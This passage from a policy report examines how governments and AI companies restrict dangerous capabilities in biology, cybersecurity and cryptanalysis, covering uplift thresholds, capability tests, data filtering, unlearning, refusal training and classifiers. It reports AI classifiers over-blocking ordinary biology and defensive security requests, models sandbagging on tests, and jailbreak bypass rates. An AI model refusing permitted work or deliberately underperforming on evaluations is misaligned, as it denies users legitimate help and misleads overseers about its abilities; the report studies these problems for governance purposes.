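Scientists who want tighter controls have criticised the wording too. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, quoted the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight, as saying the policy could be either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall called it an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. The article also reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. But drug-resistant strains are much harder to treat, and research on resistance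 can involve producing them, so at least some of these projects may fit the listed outcomes well. It is harder to judge whether they could cause serious harm to society, and the definition gives little help with that.

The broader rule covers cases that a list of known organisms would miss. If researchers in a federally funded laboratory got the mousepox result today and it might meet the definition, they would have to stop work and report it within 24 hours. The policy also bans creating mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one yet, but some scientists fear that they could threaten all life on Earth.

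The policy generally does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. It covers only institutions and researchers with federal funding, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such work would require a new statute. The Select Agent rules remain in force, so the government now uses both a list of organisms and a judgement about risk.

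### Leaving data out

The genome model Evo 2 is an example of a developer applying a restriction before training. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released it with Nvidia and several universities in February 2025. The developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Scientists can use it to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, or to draft new sequences.

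Because anyone would be able to download Evo 2, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. They kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. This rule is fairly easy to apply because genetic databases usually record what a virus infects.

As intended, Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses, and its predictions of how mutations would affect proteins in human viruses were close to random. This also makes it less useful for working out which mutations matter for the next vaccine. It is less useful, too, for work on plant viruses that damage crops and on the harmless viruses that doctors use to carry replacement genes into a patient's cells. The developers excluded all of these because they chose which viruses to leave out by type of host, which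 is a poor guide to danger.

Excluding the data seems to have done little harm to performance outside virology. Evo 2 could still distinguish harmful from harmless mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with more than 90% accuracy. In September 2025 researchers reported using Evo models to design working viruses that attack bacteria, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. But nobody has published an otherwise identical model trained on all the data, so the exact effect of the exclusion on other tasks is unknown.

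Users can also restore part of the missing ability by training a downloaded model further, as James Black and colleagues showed in 2025, so the exclusion delays misuse more than it prevents it. Controls on the data itself might stay effective for longer. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) mentioned a call by more than 100 scientists for tighter control of sensitive biological data used to train AI. Such controls would work best for data that laboratories have not yet produced, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. They would be harder to apply to general language models, which learn biology from ordinary scientific text.

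The three methods give different answers in some simple cases.

| Case | Select Agent list | 2026 experiment policy | Evo 2's data exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering plague bacteria by mail | Covered | Not covered, because nobody is changing the bacteria | Not covered, because they are not viruses |
| The mousepox experiment | Not covered | Probably covered once the result appeared | Covered |
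| Producing drug-resistant tuberculosis to study treatments | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Redesigning a harmless virus for gene therapy | Not covered | Probably not covered, because the harm would be limited | Covered |
| Studying an unaltered, newly discovered human virus | Not covered until officials add it | Probably not covered | Covered if the developers know its host |

### What the companies withhold

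The rules for chatbots are broader than any of these, because they restrict whole fields of biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable Opus model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers.

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules that summer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Fable could now help with lab results, symptoms, schoolwork and many clinical tasks. It still handed over requests in fields that Anthropic considered dual use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

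The 85% figure also suggests how broad the first version was. Anthropic still meant the new classifier to block harmful and dual-use requests, so if it worked as intended, about six in seven of the earlier blocks had stopped questions Anthropic considered harmless. The company chose the broader version deliberately, because it had judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere, and the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

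Anthropic defends the remaining blocks on the grounds that harmful and beneficial biology can closely resemble each other. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. This overlap supports caution about toxicology, but it also means that blocking toxicology could hinder research that leads to useful drugs.

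Researchers had already complained about earlier models. In spring 2026, SC Media relayed reports that a classifier on Claude Opus 4.7 was flagging computational structural biology, the study of the shapes of biological molecules. The article reported just over 30 complaints in April, covering software and cybersecurity as well as biology. People who post complaints are not a representative sample, so the count is weak evidence of how often biologists were blocked. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work.

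OpenAI has long restricted how much detail its models give as well as which subjects they cover. In June 2025 it said that its models should avoid giving the public actionable steps on dual-use topics such as virology experiments and genetic engineering. A student could still learn how a class of experiment works, but without getting a protocol. This is closer to how teachers handle such material, but the model has to judge when an explanation becomes a set of instructions.

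Google's published rules are again less specific. The December 2024 version of its prohibited-use policy bans instructions for "synthesizing or accessing illegal or regulated substances" and has no separate category for biological research. That wording relies on the government's lists and, like them, doesn't cover anything new. Google DeepMind also controls access to AlphaFold 3, a specialised tool that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Academics must apply for its parameters and may use them only for non-commercial work.

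Anthropic and OpenAI both offer vetted life scientists more help. In August, Anthropic was still limiting biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government, and had just enrolled its first participants. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, researchers could apply for that model through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards switched off. At least on this task, limiting biologists to Opus withholds little ability unless Opus also has strong safeguards.

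OpenAI offers vetted organisations its main models and GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-sciences research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) records that the model became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for the main models. Applicants must show that the research fits their institution's mission and have a named person who monitors insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised education. A university or drug company can probably meet these conditions, but a biologist working alone could not easily meet them.

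### Why laboratories and materials help

Someone who gets past these company rules still faces physical obstacles. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and spent several years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons, but none of its biological attacks is known to have killed anyone. The cult did not lack determination, since it killed people with the nerve agent sarin. Working with living organisms takes practical skill that is hard to learn from a text, and a failed attempt uses up time and materials.

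The obstacles also create opportunities to check people. A culture collection can refuse an order, as the one that supplied Harris should have done, and a DNA company can screen its orders. Most professional biologists work in institutions with safety committees and colleagues who might notice something odd. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes controlling access to biological AI tools by having these institutions vet users, since they already check researchers through hiring, training and ethics review. These checks can still fail. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 were sent by an Army laboratory scientist with authorised access to the bacteria.

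Materials are also becoming easier to obtain. Anthropic cites cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised kits and widely available equipment. Trump's May 2025 order sought to strengthen one remaining check, the screening of DNA orders. According to PolicyRisk's summary, agencies that fund life-sciences research would have to ensure that DNA for that research comes from suppliers that follow an updated screening framework. The Belfer Center has proposed a central screening system for DNA orders and federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, with a register of owners. Rules like these can be precise because they apply to a machine or a shipment and do not require a chatbot to judge a scientist's motives.

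The Select Agent list works by controlling who may possess an organism. A list of ciphers could not work that way, because everyone already has AES. Anyone with a server can run the attack on the weakened version of HAWK without ordering anything from a supplier, and an exploit for a common program can likewise be copied and used against thousands of computers. A list of ciphers would still be more exact than a list of microbes in one respect, since AES has a fixed specification and does not mutate.

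Mathematics and software do depend on one physical resource that could be monitored, computing power. A cloud company could notice a customer spending $100,000, as the search for the HAWK attack required. But the same servers run weather forecasts and train chatbots, so the company can infer much less about a customer's purpose from the bill than a supplier can from an order for plague bacteria. Monitoring also becomes less effective as computing gets cheaper, as the 40-bit key limit did.

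Defenders can repair software more easily than they can protect people against a new disease. Programmers can patch a browser within days, and organisations can replace a broken cipher, though it may take them years. A new vaccine has to be developed, tested and given to people one at a time. Answering a dangerous biology question by mistake could therefore do harm that is much harder to undo. This is a reason to accept more wrongly blocked questions in biology than in cybersecurity, provided that the answers would help someone overcome the obstacles in the laboratory.

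## How capable is too capable: thresholds and uplift

Most proposals restrict a model's help only once the model reaches a stated level of ability, because blocking a weak model that offers no more than a textbook would inconvenience honest users and protect nobody. That level is hard to specify because it depends on uplift, and the same model may give one person a lot of uplift and another none. Uplift is how much the model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already had.

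### Four points or a tripling

Suppose 2% of untrained people who attempt some harmful laboratory task succeed using textbooks and a search engine, and 6% succeed when they also have a model. There are two ways to express the gain:

absolute uplift = 6% − 2% = 4 percentage points

relative uplift = 6% ÷ 2% = 3

A rule has to specify which of these counts, and for whom. Suppose the same model raises trained biologists' success rate from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points but only a factor of 1.5. A rule triggered by a doubling of anyone's chances would cover the model because of the novices, and a rule triggered by a ten-point gain would cover it because of the biologists. But the model would not trigger the doubling rule if testers recruited only biologists, or the ten-point rule if they recruited only novices.

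Absolute uplift is the better guide to harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes. If 100 novices and five biologists tried, the model would add four successes among the novices and one among the biologists. But relative uplift may carry over better from an experiment to the real world, because testers have to use a harmless stand-in that may be easier or harder than the real task. That difference probably changes the percentages, but it might not change their ratio.

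The choice of existing tools as the baseline matters just as much. Suppose a company compares each new model with its previous one, and each release raises a novice's chance of success by a fifth. Six releases would take the success rate from 2% to about 6%, yet no single release would come close to doubling it.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For biological threats, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before the first popular chatbots. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new kinds of weapon. California's SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

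But as ordinary tools improve, more models will exceed a fixed baseline, including some that anyone can download, and restricting one more may achieve little. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for this by treating the extra risk from releasing a Google model as probably low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. That is sensible for a single company, but if every company reasons this way, they can all release the same dangerous ability, each using the others' models as justification.

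### The current wordings

OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's policy pairs each threshold with the safety argument a developer should be able to make, and Google's framework defines "critical capability levels". The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

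Two proposals from June 2026 would put similar rules into federal law. OpenAI's blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. Quartz reported that Anthropic, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, proposed giving the government power to block or delay dangerous releases and having independent evaluators review each developer's tests.

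| Document | Biological danger | Cyber danger | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | How much help is meaningful, and how well defended a target must be |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a "highly dangerous" new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without a person | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | How many systems are "many" |
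| Anthropic, July 2026 | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons, or can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | No threshold | How much help is significant |
| Google, September 2025 version | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause such harm | What scale is severe |
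| EU code of practice | Significantly lowers the barriers for attackers, or significantly increases the damage they can do | The same, for large and sophisticated attacks | What change is significant |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with a weapon that contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A cyberattack by the model itself, without meaningful human oversight, that does as much harm | What help is expert-level, and what oversight is meaningful |
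| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Materially enables a weapon that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does $1 billion in damage | A serious crime by the model itself, without meaningful human intervention, that does as much harm | What counts as enabling |
| OpenAI's proposal, June 2026 | "Severe risk" from biological and other weapons | "Severe risk" from cyber threats | The meaning of "severe risk" |
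| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Catastrophic risk from biological weapons | Catastrophic risk from attacks on critical infrastructure | When a risk is catastrophic |

Almost every row depends on a word such as "significant" or "meaningful". OpenAI's blueprint is the vaguest. Its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term "severe risk", which Khan notes it never defines. It also doesn't specify which developers it would cover.

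The documents that give numerical thresholds set them for the harm, not for the model's ability, and the thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage would be well above California's threshold and well below OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* nevertheless uses "systemic" for both what California calls catastrophic risks and what the EU calls systemic risks. These thresholds are useful to a court after a disaster, but before release a developer still has to predict whether a model could contribute to that much harm.

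The cyber clauses in the two state laws also leave a large gap because they cover only attacks that a model carries out more or less alone. If a criminal uses an exploit from a model to shut down a hospital, California's clause probably doesn't apply, however much the model helped, because a person directed the attack. OpenAI's High threshold has a milder form of this problem. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the threshold "pretty vague" and objected that models might "massively boost" human hackers before they automate anything.

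More precise wording doesn't always last. Anthropic set a numerical threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if the overall pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. It revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too. A legislature can't easily keep up with such frequent revisions.

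### No threshold for mathematics

None of these documents names mathematical ability or cryptanalysis as a danger, so a rule can cover cryptanalysis only by treating it as a cyber danger.

Suppose a model finds a way to recover RSA keys with little computing power but is poor at breaking into computers. A spy could use the method to read other people's messages. OpenAI's High threshold might cover this, if a weakness in a cipher counts as an "operationally relevant" vulnerability. Its Critical threshold and California's cyber clause probably would not, because the spy, not the model, has to carry out the attack. The EU code fits better, since the method would greatly increase the damage an attacker could do.

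Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Its threshold for automated research mentions fields where fast progress could threaten international security, which could include cryptanalysis, but the company currently tests only for the automation of AI research. Google's cyber level might cover the method, but its framework requires safeguards against misuse only when Google releases a model to outsiders. The framework therefore would not have restricted the kind of internal research that caused the alarm of December 2026.

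The companies that paused their cryptography research did so although no published threshold required it. A company could have a method that breaks RSA and still truthfully report that it had complied with its framework. Outsiders also can't tell what level of ability prompted the pause, or what would have to change for the work to resume.

OpenAI could add cryptanalysis to its framework if the harm were plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Cryptanalysis meets most of these conditions fairly easily. For example, some of the harm would be permanent, because nobody can re-encrypt a message that a foreign agency has already recorded.

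Measuring uplift is the hard part, because relative and absolute uplift can differ enormously in cryptanalysis. The attack on HAWK-512 cut the estimated work by a factor of about four trillion, but the chance that anyone could carry it out stayed practically zero. This result would have crossed a threshold based on the speed-up but not one based on the chance of success.

A threshold for mathematical ability in general would be much too broad. Frontier models already produce hundreds of new theorems, so any plausible limit would cover every frontier model, and it would restrict help with geometry as much as help with ciphers. A narrower threshold might apply once a model finds a practical attack on any cipher from a published list within a fixed budget. This threshold would be clear, but a company would have to attempt the attacks to find out whether its model had crossed it.

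### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people and not to others. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The novices attempted five tasks that together represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

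Of the people with AI models, 5.2% (roughly four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (roughly five) of those without. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any single task either. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

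Those results can't show whether the models crossed a threshold set at a doubling, because the interval includes that possibility as well as the possibility that the models made people perform slightly worse. When successes are rare, a trial needs many participants. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 6% would take about 370 people in each group, nearly five times as many as Active Site recruited.

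Trials that assess written work tend to show more uplift. In 2025 Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as high. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold, so it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

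The results of the two trials are compatible, because a person can write a good plan and still fail to keep cells alive. A company that relied only on written tests would probably restrict models earlier than it needed to. But the laboratory trial tested novices, and its result may not apply to a trained biologist who has the practical skills and lacks only the plan. Both trials also used models from 2025, which are far less capable than those of late 2026.

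### What a test can show

Such trials take months, so companies mostly test the model alone. Deciding a model's risk level still takes much judgement after the tests, as OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. In early August 2026, while Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had.

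Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the test's answers in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better on this test than the company's previous model. While working on the known flaws, Astra also found and used two that nobody had reported.

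Experts then set Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that could take over a computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's account into one with full control. These results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the threshold requires a model to exploit "many" critical systems, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the published examples are enough. OpenAI decided whether Astra met the threshold, and it also decided that its new safeguards were good enough for release. The threshold still had some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks.

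A working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it can't. Someone with better tools or more patience might succeed, as researchers did when they kept prompting Mythos to attack AES. Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may try much harder to draw out an ability than its own testers do, and it tries to allow for this by testing models with extra software and computing power.

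Anthropic's early policy called for spending 1% of a model's training compute on drawing out its abilities, and for a sixfold safety margin between tested models and the danger level. The company replaced both numbers with more general requirements in 2024, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise margin. In its current policy, it also says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

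Models can also do badly on tests on purpose, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging. When testers can't prevent it, the framework suggests assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. The assessment of biological and other weapons risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on sandbagging.

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, so the burden of proof matters. A rule that applies only once tests show a dangerous ability will miss abilities that the testers failed to draw out. Applying the rule unless the developer can rule out the ability will catch more of them, but it will also restrict some harmless models. OpenAI tightened its security as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before it decided that the model had.

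An average score can understate the risk even when the test is good. A model with a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw on each attempt will have a low average score, but if the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. An attacker with a large budget needs only one success. The problem is worst in cryptanalysis, where a single method could expose everyone who uses the same cipher.

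### Triggers that avoid defining the danger

Some rules avoid these difficulties by using a trigger that is easier to measure. The most common is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the threshold of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's June proposal, but below the threshold of 10^26 in SB 53.

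A developer can make this calculation before training begins, and no one has to decide what "significant" means. But it can be unclear what counts as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it includes failed training runs that have to restart, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run, 1 × 10^25 to repeat a failed part and 1.5 × 10^25 to generate data. The total is just over the 10^26 limit, but leaving out either of the smaller items brings it below. SB 53 does specify that later fine-tuning counts along with the original training.

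The larger problem is that training compute is only a rough guide to ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that was almost certainly below 10^26 but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models do better when they have more time to work on each question, and a limit on training compute doesn't count that time. In the longer term, the limit will also cover too many models, because ordinary ones will exceed it as computing gets cheaper.

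OpenAI has suggested measuring the model itself. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower scores. If a model gives four successive words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4, because it is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

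A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not propose a first limit or name anyone to enforce it. Perplexity may suit a limit on overall ability, but it would be a poor basis for restricting one subject, because two models could predict ordinary text equally well and differ greatly at cryptanalysis. The score also depends on which text the testers choose.

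Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers than particular models. Their trigger might be a company's annual spending on AI research, which accountants can check and which doesn't depend on how anyone trains a model. It would cover perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. Because the rules would extend to those firms' internal work, including research with unreleased models, they would have applied to the companies whose discoveries alarmed the NSA. But spending doesn't show whether a company's models can break a cipher. The trigger determines who has to test and report, so another rule must still specify which results should lead to a restriction.

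Anthropic's June proposal combines the two kinds of trigger. It would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This spares small companies and universities the cost of compliance, but it would miss a specialised model like Evo 2, whose developers excluded some viruses from its training data because of the risks. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion letters of data, which took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of Anthropic's threshold. A 2023 executive order by President Biden set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the model's release.

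## How restrictions are enforced, and what they block by mistake

A company that decides a model is too capable in some field can leave material out of the training data, try to remove knowledge after training, train the model to refuse, or screen conversations with a classifier. Each method depends on written instructions, and vague wording in them leads to wrong decisions about documents or users. To carry out their pledge against "new attacks on widely used cryptography", Anthropic and OpenAI would have to turn that phrase into different instructions for each method.

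### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer labels a sample of documents as wanted or unwanted and trains a small classifier to imitate the labels. The developer then uses the classifier to remove unwanted documents from the whole collection and trains the model on the rest. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the preferred safeguard for biological models such as Evo 2. Evo 2's developers could sort viruses by host because databases record the host. Ordinary text has no such record, so someone has to decide what counts as dangerous.

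The best-known public experiment on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology. The researchers drew up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their filter kept documents containing fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90% of the main training documents, and flagged the rest. The stricter version discarded all flagged documents. In the milder version, a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples reviewed the flagged documents used in the last stage of training.

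The classifier labeled nearly half of the documents caught by the word list as harmless, which cut the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. This gives a rough idea of how much a crude written rule can remove by mistake.

The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general knowledge and much worse on dual-use biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The models still did poorly on dual-use biology after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times the retraining that earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not a large amount of training. The filtered models could also answer well when someone supplied a passage containing the answer. That weakness would matter in cryptanalysis, where a user normally supplies the description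 of the cipher.

O'Brien and colleagues left open where dangerous biology begins, writing, "We do not confront this challenge here". They defined their target using an existing set of test questions, which covers topics such as viral vectors, the modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapy. When they checked for side effects, they left out questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the target. They found no loss in the remaining subjects, but it is unclear how much harmless virology the models lost.

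In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a restricted field, while preserving its knowledge of biology. They hid individual tokens in the training data instead of discarding whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. Discarding whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in biology and had no detectable loss in other subjects.

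These results depended on good labels, which are hard to write even for medicine. Rathi and Radford point out that the word "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security, depending on the sentence around it. They found that labelling errors made filtering less effective, but that a developer could compensate by removing more of the doubtful material. Doing so also removes some useful text.

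The companies' pledge on cryptography would be very hard to turn into a label for filtering training data, because an attack that appears in the data is no longer new. A developer could remove papers about breaking ciphers, or the mathematics behind them, and hope that the model became worse at discovering attacks. Nobody knows how well this would work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two relevant questions as unresolved: whether filtering can limit an ability closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computers is to defending them, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

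To correct a mistake in the label, the developer also has to train the model again. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce this retraining. During training, the method directs much of what a model learns from labelled material into small separate modules, which the developer can later switch off. The paper tests the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. One training run produced five versions of a model, which performed much like five models trained separately on filtered data.

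The method also worked far better than filtering when some of the labels were missing. But each module covered a whole field, so switching off the cybersecurity module would also remove help for defenders. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning starts with a finished model. The developer prepares one collection of material the model should unlearn and another it should retain. Further training then disrupts how the model processes the first collection while preserving how it processes the second. This is much cheaper than training a new model, and the developer can repeat it if the rules change.

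The two collections together have to define the boundary between hazardous and harmless tasks. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these tasks share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning, so changes aimed at one kind damage the other. It proposes collecting harmless questions from the same field and protecting the model's handling of them. A developer who wanted a model to forget code-breaking would therefore have to write down many harmless tasks that closely resemble it. Some material would belong in both collections, such as the LLL method, which factors polynomials and also breaks knapsack ciphers.

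Unlearning often looks successful until someone trains the model further. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. At first the two worked about equally well, but the effect of circuit breaking wore off quickly under further training, even harmless training. Rathi and Radford found a smaller difference. The model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much training text to learn medicine as their unlearned model needed to regain its medical ability, but the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much. The advantage of filtering depends a good deal on how carefully the developer does it.

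Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped models from using a dangerous passage that someone supplied. O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall results by combining the two.

### Training refusals

To train refusals, a developer writes example conversations in which the model helps with some requests and declines others. The model learns from these examples, and its training may never include the policy behind them. If every declined request contains the word "attack" and no accepted one does, the model may learn to refuse any request that contains the word. This would help explain why models refused defenders more often when their requests contained security-sensitive terms.

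Examples work better in pairs that differ only in the respect that matters. For the cryptography pledge, the examples might show the model explaining a published attack on AES but declining to look for a new one, and agreeing to look for a new attack on a scheme that nobody uses yet. Someone then has to decide whether the model should look for new attacks on the 7-round version of AES. If two people writing examples decide differently, the model is trained on contradictory examples, and its answer may depend on how the user phrases the question.

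Training a model to refuse questions on one subject can make it refuse others too. Rathi and Radford trained several models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. A model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. When only the medical tokens were hidden during training, the model refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and was not noticeably less helpful on other questions.

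Rathi and Radford think this model had an easier task, since it only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material. But filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Combining filtering with refusals may therefore suit a ban on a whole field better than a ban on one part of it.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps hazardous knowledge in the model but trains the model to refuse requests for it unless the company's server adds a special marker, which users cannot add. This lets a company change who gets an answer without retraining the model, but its staff must still decide which answers are hazardous.

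Developers also need to measure both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests alone. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests security analysis, proofs of concept and exploits separately. It estimates how much each answer would reduce an attacker's remaining work, and it checks for refusals of legitimate defensive requests. A similar test for cryptanalysis would have to distinguish an answer that explains a weakness from one that makes it practical to exploit.

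### Screening with classifiers

Classifiers need a written policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Its example policy allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals most tightly controlled as weapons. Anthropic uses the policy to generate artificial conversations, some allowed and some forbidden, and trains a smaller model to tell the two kinds apart. It then sets a threshold for how suspicious an exchange must look before the classifier blocks it.

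In the first results, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's classifier system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the same system reduced the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

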